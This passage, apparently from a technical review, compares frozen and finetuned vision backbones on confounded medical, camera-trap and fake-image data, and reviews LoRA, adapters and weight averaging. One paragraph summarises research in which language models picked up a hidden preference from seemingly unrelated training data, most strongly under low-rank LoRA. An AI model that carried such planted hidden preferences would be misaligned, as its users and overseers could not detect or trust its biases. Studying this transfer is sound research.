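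where $n_{11}$ to $n_{22}$ count the slides in each combination of class and centre. V is 0 when the centre carries no information about the class and 1 when it determines the class. The Waterbirds training set, with background in place of centre, has a V of 0.87.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, fell as V rose for most combinations of model and dataset. This suggests that the heads relied on the centre and that the link between centre and class did not hold in the test data, since accuracy would have risen if it had. This is the clearest evidence from field data that a frozen backbone does not protect a classifier against a confounder that the backbone encodes. The losses varied considerably, and two models, CONCH and KEEP, stayed accurate on breast cancer slides even at high V. For five of the six backbones, a simpler head based on attention weights kept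 more accuracy across the range of correlations than one built as a small transformer, and the average difference was 1.18 points.

Other measurements of frozen features also indicate that the problem is widespread. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) scores models by how tightly their features cluster by centre and compares this score with the robustness index. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) examines individual samples instead of averages and concludes that no model is uniformly robust. Where a model fails depends partly on the dataset, so a good average index is only weak evidence that the model will be robust at a particular hospital.

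### Finetuning that removes the centre

If pretrained features encode the medical centre an image came from, finetuning may remove that information. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) finetuned ten pathology models to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. They tested the models on PathoROB, a benchmark of 28 biological classes from 34 centres. Its robustness index ranges from about 0.01 to 0.97 in their results and is on a different scale from the ratio above. The table gives the index on Camelyon (lymph-node images from Dutch centres), the average index over all three PathoROB datasets, and the linear-probe score on a separate collection of patch-level tasks.

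| Model | Camelyon, before | Camelyon, after | Average, before | Average, after | Linear probe, before | Linear probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 0.544 | 0.901 | 0.757 | 0.908 | 86.3 | 85.5 |
| Virchow2 | 0.799 | 0.935 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 84.8 | 85.1 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.382 | 0.872 | 0.622 | 0.885 | 82.4 | 83.0 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 0.702 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| Phikon | 0.011 | 0.244 | 0.476 | 0.630 | 80.2 | 79.8 |

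The average index rose for all ten models. On Camelyon, Filiot and colleagues also clustered the features of Phikon-v2 without using labels and compared the clusters with the centres and with the diagnosis. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. After finetuning, agreement with the centre fell from 0.46 to 0.01, and agreement with the presence of tumour rose from 0.00 to 0.67. None of the five centres had appeared in the finetuning data, so the model had not just learned to ignore the signatures of centres it had already seen.

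Much of the signature seems to have come from the scanner. In the original feature space, images from the three centres that used the same type of scanner formed a single cluster, while images from the other two centres, each with its own scanner, formed separate clusters.

Filiot and colleagues, who work for Waiv, a company that has released two of the finetuned models, report no trade-off between robustness and performance. Their overall rankings support this, since every model improved, but the linear-probe score fell for four of the ten models, by 0.3 to 1.1 points. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a related method. The robustness index rose for every backbone, by 0.048 to 0.366, but nearest neighbours on one dataset became slightly less likely to belong to the right class.

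Both recipes train the backbone to ignore scanner and stain, and users can then freeze it for each new task. Finetuning on a cancer diagnosis, by contrast, would reward the model for using scanner and stain if one centre supplied most of the tumours. The results show that weight updates can remove a confounder when the training objective is designed to do so, much as changing the finetuning data weakened the gender cue in Wang and Russakovsky's study.

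### Diabetic retinopathy from India to France

Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels of the retina, and clinicians grade it from 0 to 4 on photographs of the back of the eye. The likely confounders are the camera, lighting and image processing. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* (Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten, 2026) trained heads to detect referable disease, meaning grade 2 or higher. The training set was APTOS, which has 3,662 photographs that an Indian eye hospital took with several cameras. The test set was MESSIDOR-2, which has 1,744 photographs that a French hospital took with one type of camera.

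The three backbones were frozen, and each had the same small two-layer head. RETFound is a large vision transformer pretrained to fill in hidden patches of retinal images. MedSigLIP was trained on medical images paired with text, and EfficientNet-B0 is a small convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet.

| Frozen backbone | AUC, APTOS | AUC, MESSIDOR-2 | F1, APTOS | F1, MESSIDOR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
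| MedSigLIP | 0.985 | 0.915 | 0.928 | 0.606 |
| RETFound | 0.984 | 0.697 | 0.917 | 0.443 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.981 | 0.745 | 0.916 | 0.365 |

The backbones performed almost equally well on images from India but very differently on images from France. Poyrazer and colleagues did not finetune any of them, but they cite an AUC of 0.822 for a RETFound model finetuned on APTOS and tested on MESSIDOR-2, which would put finetuning 0.125 ahead of freezing.

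That figure comes from a different test set. The original RETFound paper, *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* (Zhou, Chia and colleagues, 2023), reports 0.822 on IDRiD, another Indian dataset. The same finetuned model scored 0.738 on MESSIDOR-2, which reduces the apparent advantage of finetuning to 0.041.

The finetuned model's 0.738, from Zhou and colleagues, is for all five grades, while the frozen model's 0.697 is for the two-way referable task. The five-grade task is probably harder, since the finetuned model scored 0.943 on held-out APTOS images and the frozen one scored 0.984. The finetuned model still scored higher in France, so it may have generalized better. But the head and the training procedure also differed, so the size of any advantage is unknown. Measuring it would require finetuning RETFound on the referable task with the same training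 folds that Poyrazer and colleagues used for the frozen model.

It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the camera. Camera and disease could be linked in APTOS if, for example, one clinic with its own equipment saw more advanced cases, but Poyrazer and colleagues did not measure such a link. The link would be absent in MESSIDOR-2, because all its images come from the same type of camera. As in the invented example, a camera signal that adds the same amount to every score cannot lower the AUC within MESSIDOR-2, so RETFound's AUC of 0.697 means that its head ranks the French patients poorly. A camera cue might have raised its AUC in India, or its features might respond less clearly to the disease in the new images. Calculating the AUC separately for each camera in APTOS would help to decide between these explanations.

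The F1 scores suggest a further problem at the decision threshold. MedSigLIP still ranked French patients well, but its F1 fell from 0.928 to 0.606. Referable disease is rarer in MESSIDOR-2 than in APTOS (26.2% of images against 40.6%), which lowers F1 even for an unchanged model. But a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 95%, which would reproduce the APTOS F1, would still give about 0.90 on MESSIDOR-2, so prevalence explains little of the drop. EfficientNet-B0 scored below 0.415, the F1 of a classifier that refers every patient. A shift in all of a model's output scores could cause such errors, and either a confounder or simply darker photographs could cause that shift.

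Differences between the backbones complicate the ranking. MedSigLIP receives images of 448 × 448 pixels and the other two 224 × 224, so it has four times as many pixels for finding tiny lesions. Poyrazer and colleagues attribute part of its success to pretraining with text. CONCH and KEEP, the two pathology models that resisted the centre cue, also learned from images and text, but so did the CLIP ResNet-50 whose linear probe scored 7.9% on Waterbirds. Poyrazer and colleagues suspect that RETFound's features depend on the look of its training images because it was pretrained to reconstruct exact pixels. This is plausible, since encoding a camera's noise and colour helps with reconstruction, but they did not test it.

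### Does a better retinal backbone make finetuning unnecessary?

*Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* (Engelmann and Bernabeu, 2025) tests linear probes trained on one retinopathy dataset on images from another. The datasets come from India, Brazil and France, and the images were taken with cameras from four manufacturers. The paper compares the frozen features of RETFound, a successor, DERETFound, and its own smaller model, RETFound-Green, which learns to reconstruct abstract features instead of pixels. All three transferred to some extent, but RETFound-Green had 41 statistically significant wins, compared with 17 for DERETFound and 6 for RETFound.

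Those counts overstate the certainty. Engelmann and Bernabeu drew 100 random resamples from each test set and applied a significance test to the 100 pairs of scores. All the resamples come from the same patients, so drawing more of them makes even a tiny difference significant without adding information about new patients. The ranking of the models is still informative and agrees with the poor transfer of frozen RETFound to MESSIDOR-2.

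They also compared RETFound-Green with a linear probe against the finetuned versions of RETFound that its developers released. On MESSIDOR-2, the frozen model had four significant wins and the finetuned one had three. The frozen model led five to four on a dataset covering many eye diseases, and each had two wins on a third dataset. Training a linear probe with 385 parameters thus roughly matched finetuning 303 million, although the backbones differ in pretraining and resolution. The training and test images came from the same datasets, so the comparison does not show which model would do better on images from a new camera or hospital.

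Their plots of frozen features may also show a camera signature. Photographs of premature infants, taken with three camera systems, formed three clusters that did not match the disease. Engelmann and Bernabeu think the clusters may correspond to the cameras but did not check. The features of IDRiD images, which came from one clinic with one type of camera, formed two clusters, so such clusters can have other causes.

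Frozen scores are a risky way to predict which backbone will do best after finetuning. In *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology*, Zoellin, Merk and György (2026) tested 34 backbones on 39 eye-imaging tasks, with both a linear probe and full finetuning. They found that tests that took less compute were unreliable substitutes for finetuning. Pretraining on retinal images gave no consistent advantage, and the best model overall was pretrained on pathology slides. The training and test images for each task came from the same dataset, so a camera cue that helped in training would have helped in testing too.

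### The cost of freezing on chest radiographs

In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026) compared finetuned and frozen models on seven datasets with 816,183 images. They finetuned a ViT-B/16 and a ConvNeXt-B, with 86 to 89 million parameters each, from several pretrained starting points. They also trained a small head on a frozen DINOv3-7B, a self-supervised model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows how much accuracy is lost by freezing the model, without any change of hospital. It gives the AUC in per cent, averaged over the findings in each dataset, for images of 224 × 224 pixels.

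| Dataset | Frozen DINOv3-7B | Best finetuned model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest, Spain | 84.6 | 88.0 | 3.4 |
| CheXpert, USA | 76.8 | 80.5 | 3.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR, USA | 77.1 | 81.2 | 4.1 |
| ChestX-ray14, USA | 76.1 | 80.4 | 4.3 |
| UKA-CXR, Germany | 83.8 | 88.2 | 4.4 |
| Pedi-CXR, children, Vietnam | 68.8 | 73.8 | 5.0 |
| VinDr-CXR, Vietnam | 82.8 | 90.2 | 7.4 |

Choosing the best of five finetuned models for each row favours finetuning slightly, but even the weakest of the five beat the frozen model in every row, by 2.4 to 5.2 points. Using larger images, at 512 × 512 pixels, narrowed the gap to 3.7 points on VinDr-CXR and widened it slightly to 4.6 on ChestX-ray14.

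The comparison does not test for confounding, because the training and test images came from the same dataset, though from different patients. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues point out that scanners, procedures and labelling methods were the same in both sets. A model that recognised a scanner used mainly for very ill patients would therefore be more accurate on the test images, and such cues could explain part of finetuning's lead.

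One obvious candidate is the direction of the X-ray beam. When patients are too ill to stand, staff often X-ray them in bed, with the beam passing from front to back. For most other patients, it passes from back to front. The direction can therefore predict disease without being a sign of it. Every image in VinDr-CXR and Pedi-CXR, the two datasets with the largest gaps in the table, was taken from back to front. Beam direction cannot explain finetuning's advantage there, although other cues might.

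The frozen model also had a disadvantage unrelated to confounders. DINOv3 learned from natural images, so its frozen features may lack details that matter in radiographs. A frozen backbone pretrained on radiographs might do better, but Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did not include one. They say they therefore cannot separate the effect of freezing from the effect of the mismatch between natural and medical images.

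They did test finetuned models at new hospitals. Models trained on MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, classified seven findings in ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, from two other American institutions. Each of these two datasets also had a local model, trained on its own images, for comparison. At 224 pixels, the Boston models scored 1.2 to 2.7 points lower than the local models, a smaller difference than the gap between frozen and finetuned models on any of the three datasets. If the gaps are similar for the seven shared findings, a frozen model would probably still score lower than a finetuned one at a new hospital, even if the frozen model's score did not drop there.

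This is an estimate, because nobody ran the frozen model in that test. The change of hospital was also fairly mild. All three hospitals are in the United States, and the same software extracted the MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert labels from written reports, so both datasets may contain similar labelling errors. A change of country and labelling method could reduce a finetuned model's performance more.

Labelling errors may be a reason to freeze a model, based on Ye and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested how these errors affect finetuned models on VinDr-CXR. They switched a share of the positive training labels to negative, and switched negative labels to positive at a quarter of that rate. The AUC of a ViT-B/16 that started from DINOv3 fell from 90.3 to 84.7 at 10% noise and to 77.9 at 40%. The frozen DINOv3-7B scored 86.8 with clean labels at the same resolution,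 so the finetuned model was already below it at 10% noise. The frozen model would also lose accuracy if its head were trained on the noisy labels, but they did not measure how much.

### Detecting generated images

Detectors of generated images have a similar problem. A detector trained on pictures from one generator can learn the traces that generator leaves, which act as a confounder. A new generator leaves different traces, so the test images lack the cue the detector learned, as in the experiment with coloured squares on birds.

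*Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) made an influential case for freezing the pretrained model. Earlier detectors, whose whole network was trained on images from one older generator, tended to label images from newer diffusion models as real. They seemed to detect traces of the training generator and classify any image without them as real. The paper instead used frozen features from a CLIP vision transformer, with either a nearest-neighbour classifier or a linear probe. With training images from the same older generator, these detectors worked much better on images from new generators.

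The result fits the theory that freezing limits how far a new cue can grow. But the earlier detector used for comparison had a ResNet-50 backbone pretrained on ImageNet, so the two detectors differ in backbone and pretraining as well as training method. The tests also predate current image generators, so accuracy on images from those generators must be measured again.

Later work supports the idea that training the whole network makes its features less varied. In *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a detector trained in the ordinary way quickly comes to rely on patterns in the fakes it has seen, and its features collapse to a low effective rank. But the low rank doesn't show which cue the detector relies on, and some cues in these datasets don't come from the generator.

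*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined GenImage, a large dataset in which the real photographs are compressed JPEG files of many sizes, while the generated pictures are mostly uncompressed and come in a few fixed sizes. A detector can separate the two classes by compression marks or size alone. The paper found that detectors did learn from these differences, and that removing them from the training data improved accuracy on images from other generators.

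In such a dataset, file format still predicts the label when the test images come from a new generator, because the new fakes are also uncompressed. A detector that relies on compression would pass this test but fail on a generated image saved as a JPEG. Freezing the backbone may not prevent this failure if its features encode compression artifacts. A fairer test would use real and generated images saved in both formats, and report worst-group accuracy separately for the frozen and finetuned versions of one backbone.

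### Wildlife cameras

Camera traps are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. Every picture from one camera has nearly the same background, and some species visit some places far more than others, so the background predicts the species. In iWildCam, a dataset in the WILDS collection of benchmarks for distribution shifts, the out-of-distribution test images come from cameras that are not in the training data. The lighting, viewing angles and mix of species therefore change along with the backgrounds.

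*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared a linear probe with finetuning on this dataset, using the same CLIP ViT-B/16 for both. Finetuning scored a few points higher on images from both familiar and new cameras. Using the same backbone makes this a better comparison than most of those in medicine. The result contradicts the expectation that frozen models always do better on images from a new source. CLIP's frozen features may have left much room for improvement because CLIP learned mostly from captioned web pictures, while many camera-trap images are dark or blurred, or show only part of an animal.

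The finetuned model may have relied on the backgrounds more than the probe did at familiar cameras and still scored higher because it recognised animals better everywhere. This is unusually simple to check with camera traps, because they take many pictures with no animal in the frame. One could run both models on empty pictures from the training cameras and compare the scores they give each species. If the finetuned model's scores matched the species usually seen at each camera more closely than the probe's did, finetuning would have increased the model's reliance on the background.

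## Methods between freezing and full finetuning

Methods between full finetuning and a linear probe help show why finetuning is risky. If the problem is that the features change too much, models trained with methods that change them less should rely less on the confounder. But even a small update could do harm if the problem is which features change. Only some of the tests below involve a known confounder, and the others measure accuracy on the new task or under a distribution shift.

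### Low-rank updates

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and adds the product of two thin trained matrices. In the notation of *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), the new matrix is

$$W' = W_0 + \gamma BA$$

where $\gamma$ is a scale factor. For a 768 × 768 matrix in ViT-Base, $B$ has 768 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 768 columns. With a rank of $r = 16$, LoRA trains 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824. This limits the number of directions in which the matrix can change, but not how far it moves along them.

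Those few directions tend to go to the strongest training signal. *High-Dimensional Statistics* cites a result that LoRA's updates align with the leading directions of full finetuning's first gradient step. In an invented example, suppose that full finetuning would add

$$3\,u_s v_s^\top + 1\,u_c v_c^\top$$

to a weight matrix, where the first term strengthens the response to the background, the second strengthens the response to the bird, and the two are at right angles. The best rank-1 approximation keeps the background term and drops the bird term. If the bird had the stronger signal, the same limit would drop the background instead. A low rank therefore favours whichever feature dominates the update.

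*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* raises a related concern. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) attributes LoRA's resistance to wrong labels to its limited capacity to memorise outliers. To find wrong labels, it trains one LoRA of low rank and one of high rank and compares their losses on each image:

$$d_i = L(f_{\text{high}}(x_i), y_i) - L(f_{\text{low}}(x_i), y_i)$$

A clearly negative value means only the high-rank version could fit the label. On Waterbirds, a correctly labelled waterbird on land might also get a negative value. Such exceptions are the only evidence in the training set against using the background, so a model that cannot fit them may rely on the background more. This is an extrapolation from work on label noise.

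Experiments with language models show that a low LoRA rank can strengthen an unwanted cue. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies how a model picks up a hidden preference, such as a liking for one animal, from seemingly unrelated training data. With the learning rate tuned for each rank, the preference transferred most strongly at rank 1 and steadily less as the rank increased to 256. Full finetuning on the same amount of data did not transfer it. LoRA also transferred a bias more strongly than full finetuning in two other settings, although rank mattered less there. A hidden preference in text is only loosely comparable to a background in a photograph, but the result contradicts the assumption that a more restricted update is always safer.

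*FiLoRA* (2026) tests how much LoRA relies on spurious features by removing them from the input and counting how many predictions stay the same. Full finetuning and ordinary LoRA were both unstable, while FiLoRA, a variant that controls which features the update relies on, was much more stable. The other baseline was prompting, so the result does not show how LoRA compares with a linear probe. Training one vision transformer on Waterbirds with a linear probe, full finetuning, and LoRA at several ranks would show this.

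### Adapters

An adapter is a small trained network inserted into a frozen backbone. Khazem (2026), in *AdapterTune*, puts one after every transformer block. If $h$ is the vector for one token, the next block receives

$$h' = h + \alpha\left[W_{\text{up}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{down}}h + b_{\text{down}}) + b_{\text{up}}\right]$$

In ViT-Base, $W_{\text{down}}$ compresses the 768 entries of $h$ to 16, $\sigma$ applies a smooth nonlinear function, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the result back to 768. The scale $\alpha$ is normally 1. $W_{\text{up}}$ and $b_{\text{up}}$ start at zero, so the network initially computes exactly what the pretrained one does. But the new head still has to be learned, so a poor starting head can distort the features through the adapters, as in the theory of feature distortion. Khazem's formula gives about 304,000 adapter parameters for ViT-Base, or 0.35% of the backbone,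 but his table lists 1.2 million.

The table shows test accuracy in per cent for the largest and smallest of the three backbones he tested:

| Dataset | ViT-B, frozen | ViT-B, adapters | ViT-B, finetuned | DeiT-Tiny, frozen | DeiT-Tiny, adapters | DeiT-Tiny, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 98.9 | 95.3 | 87.7 | 95.5 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5 | 91.2 | 80.7 | 68.0 | 80.3 | 79.7 |
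| House numbers | 65.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 44.5 | 95.3 | 97.2 |
| Pets | 93.3 | 94.3 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 | 89.0 |
| Food | 84.3 | 90.9 | 84.4 | 66.0 | 80.6 | 85.1 |

Adapters beat the frozen backbone in all 15 combinations of dataset and backbone. Khazem also counts 10 wins over full finetuning, including the tie on house numbers. The five losses include house numbers and food on both smaller backbones. House numbers look very different from the ImageNet photographs used in pretraining, and Khazem suggests that a rank of 16 is too small for the change they require.

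The wins over finetuning may be partly due to the learning rate, which was 0.001 for every method. In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) finetuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 with the same optimiser at a rate 100 times lower. Khazem's finetuned models did worse than the frozen ones on pets with all three backbones, which suggests that 0.001 was too high for full finetuning.

These tests measure accuracy on images from the same source as the training data. They don't test confounders, and a cue that predicts the label in both the training and test sets would raise the scores. The 32-point gain on house numbers shows that adapters can make a backbone respond to features it previously encoded poorly, and a coloured square that predicts the label could be one of those features.

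### Averaging pretrained and finetuned weights

WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* (2022), places no limit on training. It finetunes the whole model and then averages the weights before and after:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{finetuned}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the result is the pretrained model, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is the finetuned one.

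The earlier two-input illustration shows how averaging could favour a core feature. Finetuning left the core input with a total weight (head weight times backbone scale) 1.8 times the confounder's. Averaging with $\alpha = 0.5$ reduces the confounder's head weight from 1.00 to 0.50 and its scale from 1.01 to 0.55, giving a total weight of 0.28. The core input's head weight also halves, to 0.59, but its scale falls only from 1.54 to 1.27 because it was already 1 before finetuning. Its total weight is 0.75, which is 2.7 times the confounder's. Averaging thus reduces newly learned features more than those the backbone already had. This advantage disappears if the backbone already had the confounder.

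The averaged model can be more accurate under distribution shift than either the pretrained or the finetuned model. Kim and colleagues finetuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, which raised its accuracy there from 68.3% to 81.3% but lowered its average accuracy on four shifted test sets from 59.5% to 58.8%. Averaging the pretrained and finetuned weights raised these figures to 81.8% and 62.5%.

### ImageNet-RIB

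Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, compare many of these methods on a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB. It consists of eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons, corrupted photographs and objects seen from unusual angles. They finetune a model on one variant, test it on the other seven, and repeat this for all eight. If $A_i^{(j)}$ is the accuracy on set $j$ after finetuning on set $i$, and $A_0^{(j)}$ the accuracy before, the average change is

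$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\ \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j\ne i}\left(A_i^{(j)} - A_0^{(j)}\right)$$

The table shows this change in points for ViT-B/16 backbones. The OpenAI and LAION-2B models were pretrained with CLIP on 400 million and 2 billion captioned images, respectively. All the backbones were trained further on ImageNet-1k before the test.

| Method | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | OpenAI | LAION-2B |
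|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| LoRA | 0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| Penalty on changing important weights | 2.8 | 0.6 | −12.7 | −12.5 |
| WiSE-FT | 3.6 | 1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 |
| LP-FT | 2.3 | −2.6 | −36.9 | −37.1 |
| Full finetuning | 1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 |

After full finetuning, the LAION-2B model's average accuracy on the eight sets fell from 61.5% to about 23%, while the ImageNet-1k model's rose from 42.7% to 44%. A large pretraining set therefore did not guarantee robustness after finetuning. Finetuning on smaller subsets of ImageNet caused larger losses in the LAION-2B model.

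For the two caption-trained backbones, the methods closest to freezing lost the least. For the ImageNet-1k backbone, WiSE-FT did better than both the linear probe and full finetuning, so the best amount of change to the weights depends on the backbone.

The number of trained parameters is a poor guide to how much finetuning lowers a model's average. Hwang and colleagues finetuned CLIP models without the extra ImageNet training, using text vectors as the head. LoRA trains fewer parameters than full finetuning, but it lowered the LAION-2B model's average by 52.5 points, compared with 37.4 for full finetuning. The penalty on changing important weights lowered it by 13.1 points.

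Partial freezing did not help in their one test of it. Finetuning had changed the second MLP layer in the sixth transformer block by an unusual amount. Freezing that layer and updating the rest increased the LAION-2B model's loss from 38.1 to 50.1 points. Partial freezing did better in Ye and colleagues' experiment with flipped labels, but they chose what to freeze by directions in feature space instead of by layer.

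The training settings account for most of the loss. With a different optimiser and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points under full finetuning instead of 38.1. The two caption-trained backbones were still the least robust of the ViT-B/16 models, but a practitioner using sensible settings would see a much smaller loss. The benchmark also can't show whether a confounder caused any of the loss, because its test sets differ from the training images in many ways at once.

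### Holding the response to described contexts

FD-Align and StarFT finetune the whole image backbone but penalise changes in how it responds to particular contexts. They specify those contexts in words, using CLIP's text encoder.

Song, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *FD-Align*, start from caption templates such as "a photo of a {class}". Averaging a template's text vector over all class names gives a vector $m_j$ that describes the context without a particular class. If $s$ is the cosine similarity and $f$ the image backbone, the probability that image $x$ belongs to context $j$ is

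$$p_j(x; f) = \frac{\exp s(f(x), m_j)}{\sum_k \exp s(f(x), m_k)}$$

Write $f_0$ for the pretrained backbone, $f_t$ for the one in training and $\mu_y$ for the text vector of class $y$. The loss over $n$ images is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{\exp s(f_t(x_i), \mu_{y_i})}{\sum_{y}\exp s(f_t(x_i), \mu_{y})} \;+\; \frac{20}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i; f_t)\,\|\,p(x_i; f_0)\big)$$

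- The first term is the ordinary classification loss. It pulls each image's vector towards the text vector of its class and away from the other classes. The text encoder is frozen, so only the image vectors move.
- The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the context probabilities have moved from their pretrained values. It is zero if they are unchanged.
- The factor of 20 sets the strength of the penalty. With two contexts, a change from 50–50 to 55–45 has a divergence of only 0.005, which the factor raises to 0.10.

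The penalty preserves the pretrained response to context. In the earlier two-input illustration, this would mean keeping the confounder's scale near its pretrained value while letting the core feature's scale grow.

Song and colleagues finetuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on 16 ImageNet images per class. The frozen model scored 63.3% on ImageNet and 42.3% on sketches of the same classes. Full finetuning raised the ImageNet score to 64.9% but left the sketch score nearly unchanged at 42.2%. FD-Align raised both, to 66.4% and 43.5%.

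Song and colleagues also finetuned on a smaller set of ImageNet photographs and tested on 19 datasets, with five labelled examples of each new class. FD-Align beat full finetuning on 16 of them, by at most 1.6 points. It did worse on skin lesions, satellite images and traffic signs. On traffic signs, its accuracy of 73.4% was also below the frozen model's 76.7%. They suggest that the templates do not describe satellite images well, and that traffic signs fill the picture and leave little context to preserve. The choice of templates matters, because seven hand-picked ones lowered average accuracy on 11 datasets to 66.3%, compared with 74.4% for the automatically filtered set and 73.4% for full finetuning.

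None of these tests measures worst-group accuracy. StarFT comes closer to a confounder test. Kim and colleagues ask a language model for likely confounders and add them to the captions, as in "a photo of a husky in the snow". Their penalty keeps an image's relative similarities to such captions for all the other classes near their pretrained values. It leaves out the image's own class because a pretrained model that is confidently wrong about that class would hinder learning.

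The table compares a CLIP ViT-B/16 before and after finetuning. For Waterbirds, Kim and colleagues finetuned on ImageNet and then used text vectors of the two bird classes as the head, so they never trained the models on Waterbirds. For iWildCam, they finetuned on its camera-trap images and tested on images from new cameras.

| Model | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | Waterbirds, average (%) | iWildCam, new cameras (%) |
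|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP with text vectors | 25.9 | 87.1 | 11.0 |
| Full finetuning | 27.1 | 85.6 | 35.6 |
| Finetuning on captions | 21.5 | 87.2 | 36.6 |
| StarFT | 40.2 | 90.1 | 37.1 |

Full finetuning hardly changed worst-group accuracy, which was already very low in the frozen model. StarFT raised it by 14.3 points, but the model still misclassified most of the worst group.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from describing the confounders. On four ImageNet shifts, finetuning on captions averaged 60.6%. Adding the penalty raised this to 63.2% with plain class captions, 63.8% with random words added to the captions, and 64.2% with confounders added. Most of the gain therefore came from keeping the model's outputs near their pretrained values, not from describing the confounders. Kim and colleagues did not report results for the random-word captions on Waterbirds, where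 the descriptions might matter more.

### Retraining a small head without group labels

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* keeps CLIP's backbone frozen and changes how the head learns, without group labels for the training images. It has three steps:

1. It removes the parts of each image vector that lie along the text vectors of the class names, and trains a linear classifier on the rest. With less information about the bird, this classifier relies more on the background. Its mistakes point to images where the background is misleading.
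2. It splits each class into images that this classifier got right and images it got wrong. A new linear head learns to predict the resulting groups.
3. It adds the head's weight vectors for the two groups of each class, which gives an ordinary classifier for the classes.

In the second step, the training loss adds $\tau \ln \pi_g$ to the score of group $g$, where $\pi_g$ is the group's share of the images and $\tau$ is close to 1. With $\tau = 1$, this subtracts 4.6 from the score of a group with 1% of the images, but only 0.4 from the score of a group with 70%. The head has to learn larger scores for the rare group to make up the difference. The adjustment is removed at test time, so the head no longer favours common groups.

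The paper compares this procedure with other ways of training a few parameters on the same frozen backbones. Prompt tuning learns vectors that take the place of words in the class descriptions. The adapters in this comparison transform only the final image and text vectors and leave the inside of the backbone alone. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent:

| Method | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
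|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text vectors, no training | 54.2 | 55.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| Linear probe | 7.9 | 11.9 | 65.9 | 28.3 |
| WiSE-FT on the two heads above | 49.8 | 85.6 | 65.9 | 80.0 |
| Prompt tuning | 61.7 | 35.0 | – | – |
| Adapters | 61.4 | 60.6 | – | – |
| *Project-Probe-Aggregate* | 84.3 | 91.1 | 87.2 | 90.4 |

On the ResNet-50, a new head with only 4,096 weights raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 76 points over the linear probe without changing the features. Adapters also did much better than the linear probe, although they train more parameters. Part of their advantage may come from starting with CLIP's text vectors instead of a new head.

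Training a linear probe on Waterbirds lowered the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy by 46 points but raised the ViT-L/14's by 39, so staying close to the pretrained model is not always safer.

For ViT-L/14 on CelebA, averaging two heads that scored 27.0% and 28.3% gave one that scored 80.0%. This can happen if the two heads make opposite errors. Suppose one head has a weight of 1 on hair colour and −1.5 on gender, and the other has 1 and +1.5. Each head misclassifies a group in which gender outweighs hair colour, but their average has no weight on gender. The paper does not report which groups each head got wrong, so this explanation is untested.

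On the ResNet-50, *Project-Probe-Aggregate* reduced average accuracy on Waterbirds from 93.5% with the linear probe to 88.3%. It also required group labels for the validation images to choose the final model. The paper includes no fully finetuned CLIP model. It reports 84.4% on Waterbirds for a CLIP ViT-B/16, while Ghosal and colleagues' finetuned ViT-B/16 reached 89.3%, but that backbone had different pretraining.

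### Removing a direction from the update

These comparisons suggest that, for confounders, the direction of a change matters more than its size. A better head fixed most errors without any change to the features, while LoRA caused large losses despite training few parameters. Limiting the size of an update can still help when the confounder was weak before finetuning, as in the averaging example.

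*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) explicitly controls the direction of the update, though in generative models rather than image classifiers. It first trains a LoRA normally and extracts one direction per adapted layer that it attributes to the spurious correlation. It then discards this LoRA and trains a new one from scratch, removing those directions from every update. In the rank-1 example above, this would remove the background term, and the update could use its one direction for the bird.

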